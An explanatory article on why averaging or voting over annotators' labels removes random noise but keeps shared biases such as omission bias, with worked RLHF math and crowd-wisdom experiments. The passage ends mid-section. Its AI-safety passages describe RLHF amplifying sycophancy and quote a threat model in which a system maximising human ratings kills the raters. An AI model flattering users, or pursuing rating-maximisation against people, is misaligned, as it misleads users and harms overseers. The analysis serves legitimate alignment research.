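# Shared Moral Biases and Random Noise in Averaged Human Labels

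## Human labels, averaging, and the argument in outline

A human label is one person's judgement of one item, such as a piece of text or an image. It might be a rating from 1 to 5 or a choice between two answers. Developers use labels to train or test AI models, and the people who make them, usually for pay, are called annotators. Annotators disagree, so developers often collect several labels for an item and combine them by taking the mean, the median or the majority vote, which is called aggregation. Aggregation works well against mistakes that differ from person to person, because a label that is too high tends to offset one that is too low, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most annotators make in the same direction. When the labels concern right and wrong, some well-known patterns in human moral judgement may be mistakes of this kind, and a model trained on the labels may learn them.

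### From a question to a reward score

Chatbot developers use human labels mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

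In an invented case, a user tells a chatbot about a neighbour who hates the barking of the user's dog. The neighbour saw that the wind had blown the garden gate open and that the dog was heading for the road. He could have shut the gate with one hand, but he walked on, hoping that a car would hit the dog, and one did. The user asks whether the neighbour is as much to blame as if he had opened the gate himself. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is that he is, more or less, because he foresaw and wanted the same result and could easily have prevented it. Answer B is that walking past was callous but that opening the gate would have been much worse.

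Annotators now compare the two answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, shows how this works in practice, although it covers general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests, not moral dilemmas. Three to five annotators scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three scores closest together, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. The resulting preference dataset, a collection of answer pairs each marked with the better answer, holds 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators.

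Suppose five annotators score the gate question 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The mean of all five is 0.2, close to a tie. The three scores closest to each other are 2, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.67, which rounds to 2. The dataset therefore records that answer B is better, and the two annotators who preferred answer A have no influence on the label.

The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually connect these numbers to the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

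P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. If the reward model gives B a score of 1.6 and A a score of 0.2, the formula gives B a probability of about 0.80 of winning. In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose. If people chose B, the penalty here is 0.22; with the two scores swapped, it would be 1.62. Training lowers the total penalty over thousands of pairs, partly by raising the scores of answers with features that the chosen answers tend to share. If annotators usually favour answers that treat a bystander leniently, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and it can do so even on questions that no annotator saw.

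In the last step, the language model writes many answers to new questions and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A user who later asks about a lifeguard who looked away may get an answer similar to answer B.

### Random noise, shared bias and differences between groups

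Suppose the annotators instead rate the neighbour's blame from 0 to 100, and assume for now that the right answer is 80. Four of them answer 70, 75, 85 and 90. One was tired and another misread the story, but the mean is still 80. Their errors are random noise, which means they differ unpredictably between annotators or occasions and average to zero.

Now suppose each of the four annotators takes off 20 points because the neighbour "didn't actually do anything". The labels become 50, 55, 65 and 70, and the mean is 60. This error is a shared bias, meaning that it points in the same direction for most annotators and so remains in the average. Adding a thousand annotators with the same habit would only make the mean more reliably 60. The annotators would also agree with one another exactly as well as they did without the bias, which makes the problem hard to notice. Wang and colleagues report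 an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and attribute it to careful recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying labels. A score that high is good evidence against noise but no evidence against a bias that all the annotators share.

A bias can survive averaging even if annotators don't copy one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point about working conditions in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change which answers annotators reward, and they propose tests of this hypothesis but have no results yet. If the effect varies independently from person to person around a stable preference, it behaves like noise and fades as labels accumulate. If it persistently pushes judgements one way, it stays in the average even when every annotator works alone. Correlation between annotators is a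 separate problem because it reduces the number of independent judgements, so averaging removes less of the noise.

Systematic differences between groups of annotators are an intermediate case between noise and shared bias. Suppose half the annotators rate the neighbour's blame at 80 and the other half at 40. The mean is 60, but it would be 72 if four in five annotators came from the first group. The result depends on whom the developer hired, and adding more annotators from the same pool does not fix this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research on such differences, including findings that annotators' beliefs and identities affect what they label as toxic language, and that datasets align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Recording who gave each label can reveal these group differences, but it can't reveal a bias that every group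 shares, because the groups' labels would not differ.

Careless answers can also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in two datasets for annotators whose own answers were inconsistent. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If their inconsistency had been pure noise, dropping them should have made little difference to the averages. The comparison cannot reveal a bias that consistent and inconsistent annotators share.

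### Omission bias and scope insensitivity

The 20 points the annotators took off for the neighbour are an instance of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. The two cases differ only in whether he opens the gate or leaves it open. The dog, the car, his motive and what he foresees are the same in both.

Scope insensitivity means valuing a benefit or harm nearly the same however many individuals it affects. Someone who gives £20 to an appeal for a shelter with ten dogs may give the same to an appeal for one with a thousand. A fixed budget could explain the equal gifts, but not why the same person, asked how good it would be to save each shelter, rates both nine out of ten. In a preference dataset, the pattern might appear as indifference between two plans for spending a charity's money, even though one helps a hundred times as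 many families as the other.

Calling either pattern a bias assumes that it is a mistake. That assumption is contested for omission bias in particular, because many people believe on reflection that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

### The case for trusting the crowd

There is good reason to expect the average of many judgements to be better than most of the judgements in it. The classic example comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton excluded 13 defective or illegible entry cards and reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the middle guess of the remaining 787 was 1,207 lb. He gave the true weight as 1,198 lb, so the middle guess was 0.8 per cent too high.

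Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, returned to Galton's worksheets and found copying errors. The corrected median guess was 1,208 lb, while the mean was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's weight. One entrant guessed that weight, 352 guessed too low and 434 too high, but the low guesses tended to miss by more, so the errors balanced. Even here, the choice of method mattered, because a vote on whether the ox weighed more than 1,197 lb would have come out wrong, by 434 to 353. Wallis also notes that trimming extreme guesses from both ends would have moved the mean towards the median and increased the error. This is a reason for some caution about discarding outlying labels, though it comes from only one contest.

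Galton thought the guesses deserved trust because the fee discouraged jokers, the prize rewarded effort, and some entrants were butchers and farmers who knew cattle well. He added that the judgements were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory". He supposed that the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues, and he took the result as a point in favour of democratic judgement.

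Much of this applies to annotation. Annotators typically judge separately, they have instructions and an incentive to follow them, and many of their errors come from haste or misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticize current practice, accept that aggregation recovers the signal when annotators understand the question in the same way, already hold stable views about it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions. Lambert offers a practical rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", whereas labels produced by AI models are low in noise and high in bias. The AI labels cost less than a cent each, against a dollar or more for a human one. If that is right, averaging should improve human labels. But the rule describes human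 data only in comparison with AI labels, and Lambert also warns that human preference data is biased towards long answers and flattery.

Galton could check the guesses against the ox's dressed weight, but there is no comparable measurement of the neighbour's blame. Machine-learning researchers would call the dressed weight a gold label, an answer taken as correct on grounds other than agreement among the annotators. Without it, Galton could have reported how closely the guesses clustered, but not whether they were close to the true weight.

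### The argument against

Item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, bluntly states the opposing worry: "Human raters make systematic errors—regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." Yudkowsky concludes that a very powerful system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. Other writers dispute the item, partly over whether wrong labels would mislead a capable learner. A more modest conclusion, that averaged ratings can teach a model people's moral mistakes along with their values, rests on five premises.

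1. Averaging keeps shared bias. This is a matter of mathematics: the expected squared error of an average has a part that shrinks as independent annotators join and a part that does not. Experiments on crowds that answer questions with known answers test how large the lasting part is in practice.

2. Most people share some moral biases. Psychologists can test this by giving participants pairs of cases that differ only in whether someone acts, or only in how many individuals benefit. An average effect is not enough. It could come from a third of the participants with a strong tendency while the rest have none, and then a median or a majority vote would remove it. The evidence has to show how many people lean the same way, and in which populations.

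3. These shared patterns are errors. No experiment settles this alone, because a survey can establish what people judge but not what they ought to judge. The evidence here is philosophical argument, helped by findings about whether people keep the judgement once they see the two cases side by side. If the premise fails for omission bias, a model that learns to go easy on the neighbour has learned something true about morality.

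4. A model trained on the labels learns the errors. Researchers can test this by training models on labels with known faults, by looking for biases in preference datasets and reward models, and by giving language models the same dilemmas that psychologists give people. Some non-moral cases are familiar enough for textbooks: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common faults of preference data that longer answers look more helpful and that annotators prefer fluent wrong answers. A moral bias might be harder to learn than a taste for length, since the model has to recognise what the cases have in common.

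5. Optimising against the reward model makes the errors matter more. An annotator's bias affects one label, but training searches for whatever scores well and makes it a habit. The evidence is a mixture of theory and training experiments, and the most developed case concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when annotators' bias creates a reward gap, in which answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than answers that do not. To a first approximation, the sign of the gap determines whether optimisation makes the model more or less sycophantic. In their computational experiments such gaps were common, and they changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. The same reasoning would apply to answers that excuse omissions if annotators' preferences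 gave those answers a similar advantage, which is something that only measurements on moral questions can establish.

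## What averaging and voting do to random and shared errors

Suppose annotators rate how acceptable it was for the neighbour to walk past the open gate, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (entirely), and suppose that the right answer is 3. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have right answers, but without one there is no error to calculate. Each label then consists of the right answer, a shared bias b that is the same for every annotator, and a noise term:

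label = right answer + b + noise

The noise is independent from one label to the next, and its variance, the average of its square, is s². The mean of n labels therefore misses the right answer by b plus the average of n noise terms. Squaring this gives

b² + 2b × (average noise) + (average noise)²

The middle term is zero on average, because the noise is. The last term is s²/n on average: the variances of n independent noise terms add up to n × s², and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n². This leaves

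expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²/n

Adding labels shrinks only the second part. Let b = 1, so annotators are one point too lenient on average, and let s = 2. The table gives the expected squared error, the width of the 95% confidence interval a researcher would report around the mean, and the chance that this interval contains the right answer, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Labels | Expected squared error | 95% interval around the mean | Chance that it contains the right answer |
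|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | ± 3.92 | 92% |
| 5 | 1.80 | ± 1.75 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.25 | ± 0.98 | 48% |
| 100 | 1.04 | ± 0.39 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0004 | ± 0.04 | practically 0 |

The error never falls below 1. With a hundred labels, a typical interval runs from about 3.6 to 4.4, which looks precise but excludes the right answer, 3. With one label, the interval is so wide that it usually includes 3.

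Bias and noise contribute equally to the expected squared error when n = s²/b², which here is four labels. With more than four, most of the error is bias, and adding labels reduces the total only a little. A set of 100 labels costs twenty times as much as a set of 5 and cuts the expected squared error from 1.80 to 1.04. Without the bias, the same spending would cut it from 0.80 to 0.04.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021), the average of many estimates converges to the truth if the estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are correct in expectation. The entry notes that the first two conditions could be much weaker, but that the last, which it calls "suspicious", is essential.

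### When the noise is correlated

The formula assumes that one annotator's noise carries no information about another's. If instead the noise of any two annotators has correlation ρ, the expected squared error of the mean becomes

b² + s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, this approaches b² + ρs². With ρ = 0.1 in the example above, the average of a hundred labels has an expected squared error of about 1.44, and adding more labels cannot bring it below 1.4.

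Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of independent labels, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), a formula due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred labels carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more labels can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is ten here. This limit is higher if the correlation exists only within groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, which leaves about 48 effective labels. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so these figures are only illustrative.

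Votes can still be correlated when people vote in separate rooms by secret ballot. *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never influence each other can still be influenced by the same things, such as shared evidence, a common language and concepts, or the heat of the room they are all in. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017), a review of methods for combining opinions, adds that people partly share a culture and have a common evolutionary history, which shapes how human senses and minds work.

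On a single question, correlated noise and shared bias look the same, since both push most annotators the same way. Across many questions, correlated noise can change direction while shared bias does not. An ambiguous sentence may mislead everyone about the gate in one story, but a different ambiguity may push judgements the other way in the next, so a model trained on thousands of stories can average out these errors. Omission bias favours leniency in every story where someone fails to act, so averaging over those stories does not remove it.

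Correlated errors can make a panel's votes worth far fewer independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Panels of ten human labels did better and were worth four to six independent votes, although Kohli estimated this by drawing labels from pooled answers, not by following individual annotators.

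### Majority votes

A majority vote's verdict is either right or wrong, so squared error does not apply to it. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the classic result on such votes in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and voters judge independently, each with the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101.

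If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With p = 0.4, the majority is right 35% of the time with three voters, 25% with eleven and 2% with 101.

To see why, suppose two voters join a group of odd size. They can change the verdict only if the leading side is ahead by one vote and both new voters vote against it. When the lead is one vote, the leading side is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. In that case, the new voters correct a wrong verdict with probability (1 − p) × p² and overturn a right one with probability p × (1 − p)². For p = 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the two extra voters help on balance. For p = 0.4 they are reversed, so the extra voters do more harm than good.

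A wide margin is reassuring only for someone who already knows that p is above one half. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of d votes is right:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

If each annotator is right with probability p = 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right with probability 0.845. A unanimous vote of five is right with probability 0.88 if p = 0.6, but 0.12 if p = 0.4, which is worse than a single vote. We can't tell from the votes which case applies, because a 60–40 split is expected both when p = 0.6 and the majority is right, and when p = 0.4 and the majority is wrong. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that it may be a mistake to apply the theorem at all without particular evidence of competence.

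Competence also varies with the question. Suppose each annotator is right with probability 0.6 on nine tenths of the questions in a dataset, and with probability 0.4 on the remaining tenth, which are about failures to prevent harm. A single annotator is right on 58% of all questions, and a majority of 101 is right on about 88%. On the questions about failures to prevent harm, though, accuracy falls from 40% for a single annotator to 2% for the majority. *Jury Theorems* describes a general version of this result, in which the accuracy of a growing group approaches the share of questions whose circumstances lead people towards the truth, plus half the share whose circumstances favour neither side, while the group gets the rest wrong.

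A majority vote can also be less accurate than the individual voters. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom* describes a worst case in which everyone answers half the questions correctly, and just under half the people answer each of the other questions correctly. Individuals are then right about 75% of the time, but the majority is right only 50% of the time. The review also gives an example from nature, in which a predator is present half the time and each animal in a herd notices it with probability 0.4 but never raises a false alarm. Each animal is right 70% of the time. A large herd that voted would be right only half the time, because most animals would always report that there is no predator. If the herd instead fled as soon as one animal reacted, a herd of ten would be right more than 99% of the time. This rule works because it takes into account that all the animals' mistakes are in the same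 direction.

### Who has the bias matters more to a vote than to a mean

Now suppose only some annotators have omission bias, and there is no noise yet. Everyone rates the neighbour's blame from 0 to 100. The right answer is 80, but annotators with the bias answer 50. If 30% of the annotators have the bias, the mean is 71, the median is 80, and a vote on whether the blame is above 65 comes out right. If 60% have it, the mean is 62, the median is 50, and the vote comes out wrong. The error in the mean is proportional to the share of annotators who have the bias. The median and the vote are unaffected while those annotators are a minority, but both give the biased answer once they are a majority.

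Noise reduces this contrast for the median. If every label also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the medians become about 74 and 59, fairly close to the means of 71 and 62. The outcomes of the votes don't change, with 67% of annotators answering yes in the first case and 41% in the second.

Neither averaging nor voting is safer in general. A developer who believes a minority of annotators share a bad habit has a reason to prefer the median or the vote. If most annotators share it, the mean at least gives some weight to those who don't. HelpSteer3-Preference discards the labels furthest from the rest, which works much like a vote here, since those labels are likely to come from the smaller group.

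### Preference pairs

The same reasoning applies to reward models. Of the two answers about the gate, answer A blames the neighbour about as much as if he had opened it, and answer B is more lenient. Suppose that, without omission bias, 60% of annotators' choices would favour A.

Turning the Bradley–Terry formula round gives the difference between the two scores as the log-odds of A, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses:

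r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

For P = 0.6 this is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Training finds this difference from the choices themselves. If a share q of the choices favours A, the average penalty for the pair is

−q × ln(P) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − P)

Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives P = q, so a reward model that fits the pair exactly reproduces the rate at which annotators chose A, whatever caused that rate.

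If omission bias lowers the log-odds of A by 1, they fall from 0.41 to −0.59, and the share of choices for A falls from 60% to about 36%. The fitted reward model then scores B higher than A. More labels cannot correct this, because they only bring the fitted difference closer to −0.59. Its standard error is about 0.21 with 100 choices and about 0.02 with 10,000. If the developer takes a majority vote before fitting the model, the result is wrong about 76% of the time with five annotators and about 99.9% of the time with 101.

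A bias of this size reverses the ranking only if between 50% and 73% of choices would otherwise have favoured A. If 90% would have favoured A without the bias, about 77% do with it, so A still ranks higher, although the gap in reward shrinks by 1. The bias therefore does the most damage on questions that would divide annotators even without it, as hard moral questions may well do.

On close calls, a bias held by a minority of annotators can decide the result. Suppose 30% of annotators have an omission bias twice as strong, which lowers their log-odds for A by 2, and the other 70% have none. The first group chooses A about 17% of the time and the second 60%, for an overall rate of 47%, so B wins. In the blame example, the minority didn't change the result of the vote because nearly all the other annotators were on the same side. Here the other annotators split 60 to 40, which leaves a margin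 small enough for the minority to overturn.

Smaller shifts matter less for any single pair. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the fitted difference in reward. Such a shift would arise if a fifth of the choices were 15 percentage points more likely to favour one answer. They point out that this small advantage, repeated across a class of questions, could consistently favour one type of answer.

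Some biases cancel in comparisons. If annotators are generous to every answer, so that both scores rise by the same amount c, then (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) is still r_A − r_B and the choices do not change. This is an advantage over ratings, where c would stay in the mean. But omission bias favours the lenient answer over the strict one. It cancels only when the two answers treat the omission alike, and then comparing them does not show how much blame the neighbour deserves.

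The Bradley–Terry model can also fail for reasons unrelated to shared bias. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies (rules by which a machine chooses its actions), gives an example in which one policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, while a steadier one averages 0.85. The steadier policy is better on average but loses about 70% of direct comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks it second, with growing confidence as data accumulate. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, lists two further problems. Preferences are sometimes circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. And when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of annotator behind them, so it is hard to tell from a preference dataset whether everyone leans slightly towards B or a minority leans towards it strongly.

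### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Subtract one annotator's label from another's in the first formula, and both the right answer and b disappear:

label 1 − label 2 = noise 1 − noise 2

Any measure built from differences between annotators, such as the spread of their ratings, is the same whether the shared bias b is 0, 1 or 5. When annotators choose between two answers, a shared bias can increase agreement. Two annotators who each choose A with probability 0.6 agree 52% of the time. If the bias lowers that probability to 0.36, they agree 54% of the time. At 0.17 they agree 72% of the time, so a developer who hired the team with the highest agreement would hire the most biased one.

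Trusting agreement is reasonable when judgements are independent and unbiased. *How wise is the crowd*, by Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, uses algebra and simulations to show that under these conditions, people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate and more competent. In its six experiments, 1,197 British participants drew this conclusion even when they knew nothing about the question or the informants, and drew it less strongly when the informants had a systematic bias.

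More elaborate methods have the same limitation. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing the right answers. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, call it one of the most influential models in the field. The model describes each annotator by a table of probabilities, such as how often that person labels a harmful answer as harmless. A computer can take the majority votes as provisional answers and estimate each annotator's table by comparing that person's labels with them. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

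Weighting votes by reliability can work very well when annotators differ in skill. In the simplest version, with two possible answers and a single accuracy p for each annotator, each vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% annotator outweighs five 60% annotators. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for annotators with individual biases and reports that it beats majority voting when their error patterns differ.

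However, the method assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the right answer is given. A shared bias breaks this assumption and can produce perverse results. For example, ten annotators might label a dataset in which half the questions are ordinary and half involve omissions. On ordinary questions, each annotator is right 90% of the time. On omission questions, nine share a bias and are each right only 10% of the time, while the tenth is still right 90% of the time. Over the whole dataset, each of the nine is right half the time, and the tenth is right 90% of the time.

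The algorithm treats the consensus of the nine as the truth. Each of them matches it on 90% of both ordinary and omission questions, so the algorithm estimates that they are 90% accurate. The tenth matches it on 90% of ordinary questions and 10% of omission questions, so the algorithm estimates an accuracy of 50%. A vote with an accuracy of 50% has a weight of zero, so the one reliable annotator loses all influence. The developer could not detect the error from the labels, because the mistaken model fits them perfectly.

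Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method on the nine language models. It was right on 70.7% of the main set of questions, compared with 72.0% for an ordinary majority vote, and on 89.5% of a second set, compared with 88.7%. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which required the correct answers, made almost no difference. Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. This is sensible for studying errors that models make and people don't, but it counts any mistake that most people make as correct.

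### Better than one annotator

None of this makes a single annotator a better choice than a crowd. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, define a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its judgements has no more expected squared error than the judgement of one member chosen at random:

E[(C − Y)²] ≤ E[(P − Y)²]

Y is the true value, C is the crowd's weighted average, P is the judgement of the chosen member and E denotes expected value. The definition allows for biased members, correlated judgements and selection that favours skilled members.

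In the example at the start, the crowd's error is b² + s²/n and an individual's is b² + s², or 1.04 against 5 for a hundred annotators. Both errors include the same squared bias, so the crowd's is smaller only because averaging reduces the noise. If annotators have different biases, averaging also reduces the error from bias. Suppose half are two points too lenient and the other half are exactly right. The squared bias of the average is 1, but the average of the individual squared biases is 2. Biases in opposite directions would cancel even more.

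Davis-Stober and colleagues find that a simple average is usually wise in this sense. It can fail if the selection favours skilled members, but some set of weights, fixed in advance, always makes the crowd at least as good. They also find that combining judgements is almost always better than relying on the best member, unless one can identify that member with certainty. The best person to add to a crowd is one whose judgements differ as much as possible from the others', even if that person is somewhat less skilled. They re-analysed an experiment on football betting and found that the crowd was biased and not particularly accurate but still better than its members.

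This is a good reason to use a panel of annotators instead of one person drawn from the same pool, but it doesn't show that the panel is right. A mean acceptability rating of 4 is more accurate than most individual annotators' ratings, but it is still one point too lenient, and a developer who uses it as a training label will teach the model the lenient answer.

The claim also depends on how one measures error. Davis-Stober and colleagues use squared error and acknowledge that other measures can change their conclusions. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom* explains that the average is sure to do at least as well as a random member only if the penalty is convex, meaning roughly that each further step away from the truth adds at least as much penalty as the last. Squared error and plain distance both qualify. But suppose that only ratings within half a point of the right answer are useful. With b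 = 1 and s = 2, a single annotator's rating falls in that range about 17% of the time, because random noise sometimes offsets the shared bias. The mean of a hundred annotators' ratings falls there less than 1% of the time.

Majority voting has the same all-or-nothing effect when annotators choose between two answers. If omission bias reduces the share of choices for the better answer from 60% to 36%, a randomly chosen annotator still picks it about one time in three, but a majority of 101 annotators picks it only about one time in a thousand.

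## Experiments on crowds whose answers can be checked

Researchers can directly measure a crowd's shared bias on questions with checkable answers, such as the final score of a football game or the number of beads in a jar, but not on the question of the neighbour's blame. They can also test whether the bias persists when people have money at stake, learn the results or answer the question in a different form.

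### Betting on the favourite

People who bet on American football often bet against a point spread, a handicap that bookmakers give the favourite (the stronger team). Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a blog post by the psychologist Joseph Simmons, describes a game in which the New England Patriots were favoured by 6.5 points over the Pittsburgh Steelers. A bet on the Patriots paid out if they won by seven points or more, and a bet on the Steelers paid out otherwise. Bookmakers try to set the spread so that both bets have an even chance of winning.

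In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment in which fans wagered more than $20,000 over a whole National Football League season. The researchers used spreads that disadvantaged favourites, which made underdogs the better bet. The crowd still chose favourites more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew this.

The bias also grew over the season, even though the bettors had money at stake and every game had a result. Simmons and colleagues think this fits the way people explain success and failure. Fans may credit their hunches when they win and blame bad luck when they lose.

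The bias probably arises because people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. According to Data Colada, a bettor's first impression is about which team will win and ignores the spread. The favourite usually is more likely to win, and people rarely talk themselves out of a first impression. The same bias appeared in a contest at the Wharton business school, where all of Simmons's competitors picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

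Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence in point spread predictions*, also found the bias in basketball, among 248 people who had passed a short test on how spreads work. Participants picked the favourite against the spread 64.4% of the time. More of them did so in games where they were faster to name the outright winner, as would be expected if they were substituting the easier question of who would win for the harder one of who would beat the spread. Favourites beat the spread in 26 of the 44 games, so preferring them may have been reasonable, but participants were no more likely to back the favourite in the games where it beat the spread. The football experiment is stronger evidence of a mistake, because its spreads made favourites the worse choice.

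Majority voting exaggerates this kind of bias. In the basketball study, 64.4% of individual picks went to the favourite, but the majority picked the favourite in 34 of the 44 games, or 77%. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, cite a larger example from a fantasy football league with thousands of players. The crowd picked the favourite in more than 90% of games, although favourites and underdogs were equally likely to win against the spread.

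Betting records show a similar pattern. Paul, Weinbach and Wilson (2014), in *Bettor Habits When Point Spreads and Money lines are Offered*, compared point-spread bets with bets on who wins outright. The percentage of bets on the favourite was nearly the same in both markets, even though a favourite can win the game and still fail to beat the spread. Shank, in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, found that the favourite's share of the bets rises as more people bet on a game. The larger crowds were no less biased, perhaps because the biggest games attract more casual bettors.

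### Changing the question

Simmons and colleagues also had the crowd predict games by estimating the difference in points between the two teams. These predictions were unbiased and more accurate than picks against the spread. If the Patriots are favored by 6.5 points, someone who expects them to win by four has in effect picked the Steelers, but might well have picked the Patriots if asked to choose a side. The fans evidently knew enough to avoid the bias, but the choice format kept them from using that knowledge.

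Asking people for numbers does not always improve their answers. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments with 10,895 participants and 724 professional games, mostly baseball, hockey and basketball. Some participants only picked the winner of each game, while others predicted the final score first. Kelly counted a pick as wise if betting odds favored that team, because actual results were too noisy a standard: the likelier team won only 57.7% of the time. In 16 of the 18 experiments that compared these two groups, the people who predicted scores first made fewer wise picks, by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in eight of them.

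Kelly argues that predicting a score makes people think of details, such as the quality of the pitchers, that add little to what the teams' win–loss records already show, so they give the records too little weight. Predicting something irrelevant, such as the temperature, did no comparable harm, which is evidence against fatigue as the cause.

The two findings are compatible. In Kelly's experiments, people's first impressions addressed the right question, and extra detail diluted them. But when people pick against a point spread, their first impressions address the wrong question, and estimating the margin makes them consider the right one. So a developer can't assume that ratings are less biased than choices, or the reverse, without knowing how people arrive at each.

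### Inaccurate, but better than its members

Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed data from the football experiment, which Simmons and colleagues had presented as evidence against the wisdom of crowds. They confirmed that changing the betting information made individuals more biased, but found that the crowd still had a lower squared error than its members in every version of the experiment.

An invented game shows how both conclusions can be right. Suppose 64% of bettors pick the favourite, which has a 45% chance of beating the spread. A bettor chosen at random is right 48.6% of the time. The majority vote picks the favourite, so it is right only 45% of the time, less often than the average bettor.

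We can score a pick of the favourite as 1 and a pick of the underdog as 0, and score the result the same way. The average pick is then 0.64, and its expected squared error is 0.28, much lower than the 0.51 for a single bettor's pick. But someone who knew nothing about football and always answered 0.5 would do better than the crowd, with an error of 0.25.

### Counting objects in a jar

In the football experiment, the bias came from the kind of answer people had to give. Guesses about the number of objects in a jar are biased even though people give a number directly, and the method of aggregation determines whether the crowd's estimate is too high or too low. In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) showed 812 people one jar each and offered a cash prize for the closest guess. The five jars held between 54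 and 27,852 objects.

Most people guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high. The median was below the true number for four of the five jars, and the mean was above it for four of the five. Neither was consistently more accurate. Galton preferred the median because the mean gives cranks influence "in proportion to their crankiness", but the median did not remove the error in this experiment because most people erred in the same direction.

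The errors followed a regular pattern. The logarithms of the guesses had roughly a normal distribution, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ depended on the true number J:

μ = 0.87 × ln(J) + 0.68

σ = 0.16 × ln(J) − 0.30

For a distribution of this shape, the expected median guess is e^μ and the expected mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). With 5,897 objects in the jar, the formulas give a median of about 3,800 and a mean of about 6,800. If people voted on whether the jar held more than 5,000 objects, the majority would wrongly vote no.

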